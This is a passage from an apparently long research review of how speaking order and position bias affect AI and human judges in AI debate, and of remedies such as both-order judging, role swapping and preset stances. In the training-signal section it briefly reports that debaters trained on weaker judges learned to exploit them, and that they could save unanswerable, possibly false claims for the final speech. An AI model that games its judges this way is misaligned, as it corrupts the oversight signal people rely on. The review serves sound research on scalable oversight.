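Carro and colleagues reran each debate with the other model choosing and speaking first, but this only partly controls for the order of the answers. If both models chose the same answer, that answer went first both times. If they chose different answers, each model defended the same answer in both debates, and each answer went first once. The researchers could therefore check their result by counting only the questions on which the models chose different answers.

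The result agrees with Kovařík and Carey's prediction that the last speaker has an advantage, but it is weak support until someone separates the effect of speaking second from the effect of having the more acceptable answer.

### How much order matters to other AI judges

Judges with similar overall accuracy can differ in how much order affects them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had AI judges read debates and decide whether claims about COVID-19 were true. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B 70.7%. But in further tests, which also covered claims about the climate, GPT-4o's accuracy depended more than Qwen's on whether the correct debater spoke first, so a more capable judge is not necessarily less biased.

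Order had little effect in a system that detects fake news. In *Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025), copies of GPT-4o argued over whether a news item was real, and a panel of AI judges scored both sides. Reversing the speaking order for 200 items changed 12 verdicts, while keeping the original order but renaming the two sides "Supporter" and "Skeptic" changed 9.

Some of these changes were probably random, since the debaters' words vary from run to run. Rerunning the debates unchanged would show how many. Even if order caused all 12 changes and every one favoured the same side, that side would have gained only 6 percentage points. The scores in these cases moved by no more than 5 points on a 35-point scale, so order seems to have decided only close cases.

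The design of this system may have made it less sensitive to order. One agent writes a neutral summary of the debate, and five others then score the sides on separate criteria, such as factual accuracy and the reliability of sources. A single judge that reads a transcript and gives one verdict might be more sensitive. Many of the news items may also have been so easy that the order of the arguments could not change the answer.

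Longer debates raise a different problem, because the judge has to keep track of many arguments. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, asked four models, including GPT-4o, to rank the arguments in a debate by strength. One debate had 39 arguments. The researchers compared these rankings with scores from a formal method, which lowers an argument's score when others attack it and raises it when others support it, depending on how strong those attackers and supporters are.

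With a simple prompt, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.11, where 1 means perfect agreement. Prompts with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46 on a set of shorter debates and 0.35 on a set that included the longest ones. The position and length of the arguments biased the models' rankings, and better prompts reduced both biases. All four models are now old, so the effects may differ in size for current judges.

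However, an argument's position can be relevant to its strength. An argument made near the end has had less time to attract objections, so the formal method may rightly score it higher than an early argument that somebody refuted. A judge who favours late arguments could be responding to the lack of a reply. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether a good reply exists, which the transcript alone may not reveal.

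### People and AI judges reading the same debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used simultaneous turns to avoid the second speaker's advantage. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. One pair concerned whether the United States in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic flight or had only funded early research. The researchers presented the arguments in both orders. Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

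The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

The improvements for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was Gemma's decline. The paper's title fairly describes the gains, but people also had far more mistakes to correct, because about half of them began with a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected a net 28% of people's initial errors and 37% of GPT-5.2's. All the AI judges except Gemma were much more accurate than people after the debate.

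Carro and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison by instructing the AI judges to hold a false general belief in half of the cases. The five larger models then started between 50% and 54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10 points and GPT-4o gained 7, while the other three changed by less than 2. Even the largest of these gains was smaller than the 16 points that people gained. But a model instructed to hold a belief may treat it as a role to keep up, whereas a person can drop a false belief.

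Showing each debate in both orders stops a judge's preference for a position from favoring true or false statements on average, but the preference can still affect individual verdicts. A judge that always chose the first side would be right 50% of the time, however much it knew. Gemma, the small model, scored close to 50% after the debate. It may have switched from using its own knowledge to choosing by position, or it may have found the false arguments as convincing as the true ones. Comparing its verdicts on the two orders of each debate would distinguish these explanations.

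In Rahman's experiments, people's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, almost the same as GPT-4o's 69.8%. Yet people and GPT-4o gave the same verdict only 67.9% of the time. If each was right 70% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so their mistakes overlapped only moderately. An order effect found in AI judges therefore may not occur in people, even when the two are equally accurate.

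### Why the direction differs

Speaking second gives a debater the chance to reply, as in Carro's sequential debates. In the detective debates, the second speaker still had the last word but had much less of this advantage, because the researchers had fixed the content of each speech and allowed no new evidence in rebuttals.

Speaking first lets a debater frame the case. Suppose a judge has to decide whether Mill Street should close, and the same two speeches can be given in either order. If the debate opens with a child who was nearly hit by a car, the judge may see the lorries as an inconvenience to weigh against a child's life. If it opens with the lorries, the same judge may see a practical obstacle that the other side has to overcome before anything else matters. This framing would produce primacy, and it could explain the results with human judges, if their preference for the first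 speaker is real.

The first debater's framing can also draw the second away from its own best argument. The second debater would then be at a disadvantage, despite having more information. This would most affect debaters who respond to whatever they have just read, while skilled ones would answer briefly and move on to their strongest point.

A judge may also prefer the first or second position regardless of what the speeches contain. Based on Igoe's experiments, this preference may be small in the newest models.

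Like output interference and belief adjustment, these effects can partly cancel, so a small overall gap between speaking orders may hide large ones.

To separate the effects, researchers could have the same debaters argue the same questions under several conditions:

| Condition | What a change in verdict would measure |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous speeches, shown in both orders | Framing of the judge plus any preference for a position |
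| The two answers without arguments, shown in both orders | Preference for a position |
| Sequential debates, rerun with the speakers reversed | All the effects together, including replies and framing of the opponent |

The debaters would need to keep the same answers throughout, so that neither position got the easier one. Subtracting the first result from the third would estimate how much order matters through its effect on what the debaters write. The estimate would be rough because a judge may respond to position differently when one speech answers the other.

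*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) studies legal disputes with an approach similar to the first condition. Advocate models write the arguments in advance for 15 appeal cases on which the human judges disagreed, and the researchers vary the order in which judge models read the arguments. These cases suit a study of order because a judge with no clear reason to prefer either side is easier to sway by position. The cases can't show whether order makes the verdicts less accurate, since experts disagree about the right answers.

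### Verdicts as a training signal

Irving and colleagues proposed debate partly as a way to train AI systems. Training rewards the debater the judge picks, which makes whatever that debater did more likely. If verdicts depend on speaking order, some of that reward is unrelated to the quality of the arguments. Carro and colleagues (2026) cite work in which debaters trained on a weaker model's verdicts became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

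A judge's preference for the first or second speaker does less harm if developers randomize the speaking order. The preference then favours true and false answers equally often, but it still makes the training signal noisier. Suppose speaking order really did cause the results for the detective stories. A debater accusing the real culprit would win 63% of the time when speaking first and 41% when speaking second, an average of 52%, compared with 48% for the opponent. Speaking first would raise a debater's win rate by 22 points and being right would raise it by only 4, so developers would need a very large number of debates to teach a model that being right helps it win.

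The harm is greater when speaking order depends on the answer. This can happen if one debater chooses its answer and always speaks first. Suppose a right answer wins 50% of the time when its defender speaks first and 70% when its defender speaks second, which averages 60% with random order. If the first speaker chooses the right answer in 80% of debates, right answers win only

0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 70% = 54%

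of the time. The more often the first speaker is right, the more the judge's preference works against the truth.

Random order also leaves some bad incentives in place. In a sequential debate, a debater that sometimes speaks last can learn to save its most damaging claim for the final speech, whether or not the claim is true. An opponent of closing Mill Street might end by saying that ambulances depend on the street. If the judge believes this and nobody can reply, training rewards the tactic, even if each debater speaks last exactly half the time. The detective debates' rule against new evidence in rebuttals would limit this tactic if someone enforced it.

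Adding judges does not remove a bias that they all share. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from increasing panels of AI judges from three to seven. Discarding uncertain verdicts might help, but the evidence conflicts. In Carro and colleagues' study, human verdicts were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when judges rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100. In the detective study, people who chose one of the top two confidence ratings on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time, so selecting confident verdicts would have been a poor way to improve the training signal there.

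Developers may also train debaters on an AI judge's verdicts because human verdicts are slow and expensive. This could teach the debaters to exploit preferences that the judge has but people don't. In the unmanipulated detective debates, people chose the first speaker 71% of the time, while the AI judges did so in 9 of 24 verdicts. With so few stories, this difference may have little to do with order. A developer could check by having people and the AI judge read a sample of debates in both orders before training.

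## Tests of remedies

A developer who finds an order effect can change how models write the arguments or how a judge reads them. A judge that reads the same speeches in both orders still won't see an argument that neither side made. Having each side write alone can change which arguments get made, but it doesn't stop a judge from favouring whatever it reads first. Most published tests of these remedies measure accuracy, which is an imperfect measure of order bias because it can stay the same while the bias falls and can rise for reasons unrelated to order.

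### Arguing the other side first

In opposite-first generation, a model writes the case against its default answer before the case for it. On Mill Street, the council would first ask for a quick recommendation. If the model recommended closure, the council would start a new conversation and ask for the reasons against closure, then the reasons for it, then a recommendation. This requires only one short extra answer and two lists. The method is meant to produce a full set of reasons for the less favoured side before the model has written anything it might stick to.

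The idea has a precedent in research on people. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston had people with firm views on the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. People in this situation tend to think the study that agrees with them is better, and to end up more convinced than before. Asking the participants whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had gone the other way removed the bias, but simply asking them to be unbiased did not help.

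That is good evidence that thinking about the other side helps, but weak evidence about order, because the participants were judging finished studies rather than listing reasons. The query-theory experiments are closer to the proposed remedy. In those, reversing the order in which people listed their reasons weakened the effect of wording but didn't remove it.

Arguing the opposite case first could also replace one bias with another. Suppose a model favours its default answer by ℓ too much, in log-odds, for reasons unrelated to order, and that whichever side it argues first gains a further d. Its error in favour of the default is then:

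- ℓ + d if it argues for the default first
- ℓ − d if it argues for the opposite first
- ℓ if the council averages the two orders

With ℓ at 0.4 and d at 0.3, arguing the opposite first cuts the error from 0.7 to 0.1, while averaging leaves 0.4. But if d is 1, as in the toy model of output interference, the error goes from 1.4 to −0.6, so the model leans too far the other way. Arguing the opposite first beats averaging only when d is less than twice ℓ. The council can estimate d by running both orders, since their errors differ by 2d. To estimate ℓ, it would need to know the right answer, so averaging seems the safer choice for a question like Mill Street.

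Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024), in *Let's Argue Both Sides*, tested a related prompt on nine models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini. They told the model to argue, for each possible answer, why it could be right and why it could not, and then to choose the answer with the strongest argument. In a second version, they also asked for the assumptions behind each argument. Across nine tasks, at least one version beat both a plain question and ordinary step-by-step reasoning in 38 of the 81 combinations of model and task.

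That 47% success rate is within the range expected by chance. With four equally good prompts, one of the two new ones would come first about half the time if their scores varied independently, and about a third of the time if those two always scored alike. The results also varied a lot by task. Every model rated the quality of arguments better with at least one of the new prompts, and GPT-4o mini's score on that task rose from 55.8% to 72.0%. On multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions, the same model's score fell from 66.1% to 58.3% even with the better of the two new prompts.

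The average gain over step-by-step reasoning was 3.2 points for the smallest models, 2.7 for medium-sized ones and just under 1 for the two largest. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggest that a stronger model can write such a convincing argument for a wrong answer that it misleads itself. They did not test this directly, and two models are too few to establish a trend. The risk is still worth taking seriously with today's much stronger models, although they should also be better at spotting a bad argument.

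The prompt always had the model argue for an answer before arguing against it, so the experiment can't show whether the order mattered. A second prompt with the order reversed would have tested that. The model presumably also worked through the possible answers in the order listed, so its arguments about the first answer could have affected what it wrote about the last.

Asking for objections can also act as a hint. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, compared asking models what evidence supports a claim with asking what evidence challenges it, and found that the slant changed how accurately the models answered. A model asked for reasons against closure may infer that the council has doubts. Kim and Torr instead propose running several versions of one model, pushing the internal activity of each by a different amount along the direction of the slant, and blending the outputs.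 They report that this matched or beat debate among copies of one model with much less computation. But their method targets slanted questions and may not help when the slant comes from a list the model wrote itself.

### Writing the two cases separately

A more direct way to prevent crowding out is to ask for each list in its own conversation and have a fresh copy of the model read both, as in the experiment proposed earlier. If the council has already run both orders and asked for the lists one at a time, it can use the first list from each run, f₁ and a₁, and discard the second lists. The model wrote each first list before it had written anything for the other side.

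The fresh copy has no earlier answer to defend, so writing the lists separately also deals with commitment. But it doesn't change how the copy weighs the two lists, and neither list includes replies to the other. The list in favour of closure won't cover how the shops would get their deliveries, because its author never read the objection about lorries.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*, added replies to this design. For each possible answer, they told a copy of GPT-3.5 that the answer was correct and asked it to explain why. A critic then tried to persuade each copy that it was wrong, and the copy defended its answer. Finally, a judge read all the exchanges and chose an answer.

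Preset stances guarantee that every answer on the list has an advocate. The aim was to include answers that a model would not propose by itself. When Fang and colleagues tested ordinary peer debate, more than half of the wrong final answers came from questions on which all three agents had started with the same wrong answer. Discussion is unlikely to lead to the right answer if no agent proposes it.

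The full method scored highest on all five sets of questions, but it beat the best alternative by only 1.0 to 2.8 points. On two of the sets, which had 300 questions each, it led by four and six questions.

The researchers also removed the critics and gave the judge only the separately written cases. Scores fell from 68.2% to 60.3% on fact-checking, from 82.7% to 76.3% on reading comprehension and from 79.3% to 75.0% on common-sense questions. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored 78.3% on the same reading questions and 74.7% on the common-sense ones. Writing the cases separately therefore gave no clear benefit unless a critic tested them. It may still have prevented crowding out, which the researchers did not measure. The judge may have had every relevant argument and still chosen badly.

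Preset stances also often failed to hold. In a test on true-or-false claims, one copy of the model was told to defend "true" and another "false", and both were instructed to hold their positions. After a single round with the critic, more than half of the pairs agreed. The copy defending the wrong answer abandoned its position ten percentage points more often, but the copy defending the right answer often did so too.

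Another drawback is that equally polished arguments make good and bad answers look more alike. *Arguments that Alter Minds* measured this with 200 answers to common-sense questions, half of them right. GPT-4o wrote two sentences arguing for each answer and, in a separate prompt, two arguing against it. People and 17 models then rated how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table, calculated from the published averages, shows how much higher they rated right answers than wrong ones.

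| Raters | Social situations, no arguments | Social situations, both arguments | General common sense, no arguments | General common sense, both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.77 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 1.46 |
| OpenAI models | 1.72 | 0.96 | 2.06 | 1.27 |
| Other models | 1.07 | 0.53 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Reading both sides shrank the gap in every case, by about half for the non-OpenAI models. If closing Mill Street were plainly a bad idea, two well-written lists of equal length might hide that from the council. The effect could be smaller with longer arguments that contain real evidence, since GPT-4o was told to defend its side "no matter what" in two sentences.

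When raters saw both arguments, the one against tended to have more influence. The models always read the argument in favour first, so recency could explain part of this. But the arguments against also had a larger effect when they appeared alone. On the social questions, they lowered the OpenAI models' ratings by 1.22 points on average, while the arguments in favour raised them by 0.57. Some of that difference was because right answers already had high ratings and little room to rise.

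### Judging the same speeches in both orders

Judging a debate in both orders takes little extra compute, because the judge only rereads existing speeches. If the content of the debate favors side A by c in log-odds, and the judge adds b to whichever side comes first, then its estimate for A is c + b when A goes first and c − b when A goes second, which averages to c. A judge that gives only a verdict will name the same side both times when c is larger in magnitude than b, and switch sides when it is smaller.

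Khan and colleagues judged their debates this way because swapping the answers could greatly change a model's accuracy. GPT-3.5 had the strongest preference for a position, while human judges showed little preference when they had a debate to read. GPT-4-Turbo was less confident on average when the swap reversed its verdict, but in 25% of cases it remained over 98% confident despite the reversal. Discarding uncertain verdicts would therefore not have removed all the verdicts that depended on order.

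In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test at Google DeepMind, with nine sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Judges often favoured one position, more so in debates than in the other formats. Using both orders did not significantly change the judges' average accuracy, slightly reduced its variance, and left the average position they chose unchanged. Kenton and colleagues concluded that randomising the order is enough.

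That conclusion is reasonable for measuring average accuracy, but not for individual decisions. Suppose that out of 100 debates, a judge is right in both orders in 60, wrong in both in 10, and picks whichever side comes first in the other 30. With random orders, it gets about 75 right (60 + 15). Averaging its accuracy over both orders also gives 75%, without the random variation. The average position of the side it picks also stays the same, because the judge still favours the first side on each reading.

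The benefit comes from comparing the two verdicts on each debate, which identifies the 30 contradictory cases so that a developer can send them to a person or a better judge. In the remaining 70, the judge is right 60 times, or 86%. Kenton and colleagues averaged the results from the two orders, so their test could not have shown this benefit. They also generated a new debate for the reverse order instead of showing the same speeches again, which makes their procedure closer to role swapping. The council has only one decision to make about one street, so a random order would leave the matter to chance.

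Two sides can appear in only two orders, so judging both orders covers every possibility. Three proposals for Mill Street, such as closing it, leaving it open and making it one-way, can appear in six orders. Rotating the list so that each proposal takes each place once covers only three of them. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, measured how much order still matters after rotation, using models that pick from a list of options in one step without writing reasons. Across two open models and five sets of questions, shuffling the options changed 18.6% of answers when a model read the list once, and 9.3% when the researchers averaged over every rotation.

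Their alternative, called Runoff, first has the model score each option by itself. It then keeps the few options with the highest scores, ranks them by score, and averages the model's choices over the rotations of that ranking. The calculation never uses the original order, and shuffling the options changed no answers on the two open models. Runoff can also take less compute. With 20 options and three finalists, the model reads 29 entries (20 + 3 × 3), compared with 400 for full rotation.

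Accuracy was lower than with full rotation, by an average of 1.0 points for one model and 1.6 for the other. The drop was larger on some reasoning questions, where the first stage more often eliminated the right answer.

Huang's results also support Khan's warning about confidence. Shuffling changed more than a third of Qwen3-8B's answers when its separate scores gave its top option a probability below 0.8, but only 7% when they gave it at least 0.999. Its stated confidence after reading the whole list averaged between 93% and 99.5% throughout this range. Scoring each option alone may therefore be a better way than stated confidence to find decisions that depend on order. A judge of debates could similarly rate each side's case separately before comparing them, although it couldn't score a rebuttal properly without the speech it answers.

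### Speaking at the same time

When debaters take turns simultaneously, each side writes its opening speech without seeing the other's, but can still reply in later rounds. In Khan's debates, each debater also saw a transcript that put its own speeches first, so both sides' transcripts followed the same ordering rule.

Kenton and colleagues compared simultaneous debates with sequential ones. They found no significant difference in the judges' accuracy, and took this as a sign that the second speaker's advantage is unimportant.

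Accuracy can't settle that question either. In the earlier training example, speaking second gave the right answer a 20-point advantage, but with random order the judge's overall accuracy was 60%. Simultaneous debates could have the same accuracy without that advantage, so the test requires win rates for each speaking position.

Another test is to remove the later speeches and see how many verdicts change. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) did this with coding and logic problems. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and the two exchanged simultaneous rebuttals. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the pairings where debate helped, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same with and without the rebuttals. If rebuttals change so few verdicts, having the last one can't matter much in debates like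 these.

The comparison also suggests a format that uses less compute, with one answer, one critique and one verdict. This removes the contest over the last word, but the two roles aren't symmetrical, since the critic has to read the solution first. Like the self-critic that starts from a draft, the critic may overlook whatever the solution leaves out.

Even so, the critic was often useful. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well they identify correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with hearing only from the proposer, adding a critic changed the score as follows:

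| Debater and judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Coding | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Coding | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Coding | −0.2 (not significant) |

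In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked the critic's claims itself. The gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. These conditions plausibly explain the results, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

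This critic was free to agree with the proposer, whereas Fang's copies had to defend whatever answer they received. That freedom may prevent some of the harm that polished arguments for bad answers cause. When the critics were wrong, they had mostly approved a faulty solution rather than invented an objection to a sound one. A council using this format would let the critic say when the objections to closure are weak.

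These tests all used problems with checkable answers and debaters not trained to debate. Training could make rebuttals matter more, because debaters might learn to exploit the last word or to expose each other's mistakes.

### Running the debate again with the roles swapped

As the feature debate showed, both-order judging can't detect an advantage that comes from what the debaters write. Suppose side A supports closing Mill Street. When A drafts first, the content of the whole debate is worth +0.8 in log-odds to A. When A drafts second, it is worth −0.2, perhaps because A spends its speech answering the point about lorries and never gets to the schoolchildren. The judge also adds 0.5 to whichever side it reads first. Its log-odds in favour of A are:

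| | A shown first | A shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drafts first | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.8 |
| A drafts second | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 | −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7 | −0.2 |

If the council holds only the first debate and has it judged in both orders, the judge's bonus cancels out and the result is 0.8, a 69% probability for closure. If it holds only the second debate instead, the same procedure gives −0.2, or 45%. Either result would look free of order bias, and reshuffling the transcript would not reveal the problem.

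Role swapping means holding both debates. If the judge reads each one in the order in which the sides spoke, its estimates are 1.3 and −0.7, which average 0.3, or 57%. Averaging them cancels both the reading bonus and the advantage of drafting first.

The calculation assumes that the effects are additive, meaning that the reading bonus is the same size whatever the speeches contain. If the bonus were 0.9 in the second debate instead of 0.5, the two estimates would be 1.3 and −1.1, and their average would be 0.1. Judging both debates in both orders would still give 0.3, because the bonus cancels within each debate. The extra readings add little computation. A debate with three rounds has six speeches, so role swapping takes 12 speeches and two verdicts, while judging both debates in both orders takes the same 12 speeches and four verdicts.

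An average of 0.3 treats the sides equally, but it may be wrong. In the deliveries example based on Kovařík and Carey's model, the two orders averaged about 0.51 when the truth was 1. The difference between 0.8 and −0.2 may be the most useful result for the council, because it shows that the recommendation depends on who drafted first. The council could then give both sides another turn, or write the two cases separately and see which result they support.

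The council would also have to allow for chance. If differences in content made the results of repeated debates in the same order vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between one debate in each order would have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a gap of 1 could easily be luck. With four debates in each order, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages would fall to about 0.35.

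Role swapping is more complicated when the debaters are different models. Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters exchange answers and averaged the win rates, because some answers are easier to defend than others. This works well when the debaters take turns simultaneously. If the debate is sequential and the same model speaks first both times, each answer is still defended once from each position and once by each model. That compares the answers fairly, but it gives one model the first position in both debates, so it doesn't compare the models fairly. To compare both, a developer needs four debates, one for each combination of who defends which answer and who speaks first.

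### Matching remedies to biases

Some remedies change how firmly a model holds its answer but don't address the order of the arguments. Prompting a model to be less agreeable can protect wrong answers as well as right ones, and keeping the first solution helps only when that solution is good. The table therefore covers only remedies that change how models write or read the arguments. Most of its entries are inferences from how each procedure works, because experiments have seldom measured the four biases separately.

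| Remedy | Crowding out | Primacy or recency | Commitment | Preference for a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite-first generation | Protects the opposite case, but may weaken the default one | May reverse it | May weaken it, or commit the model to the opposite side | No effect |
| Separate writing, with a fresh reader | Prevents it | No effect | Prevents it, since the reader has not answered before | No effect |
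| Preset stances with critics | Prevents it in the opening cases | No effect | Gives every answer an advocate, though advocates often give way | No effect |
| Both-order judging | No effect | Averages it out and exposes close cases | No effect | Averages it out and exposes close cases |
| Simultaneous turns | Prevents it in the opening speeches only | No effect | Lets each side answer independently, but may harden those answers | No effect |
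| Role swapping | Balances it between the sides, but may not recover missing arguments | Averages it out if the effects are additive | Balances it between the sides | Averages it out if the effects are additive |
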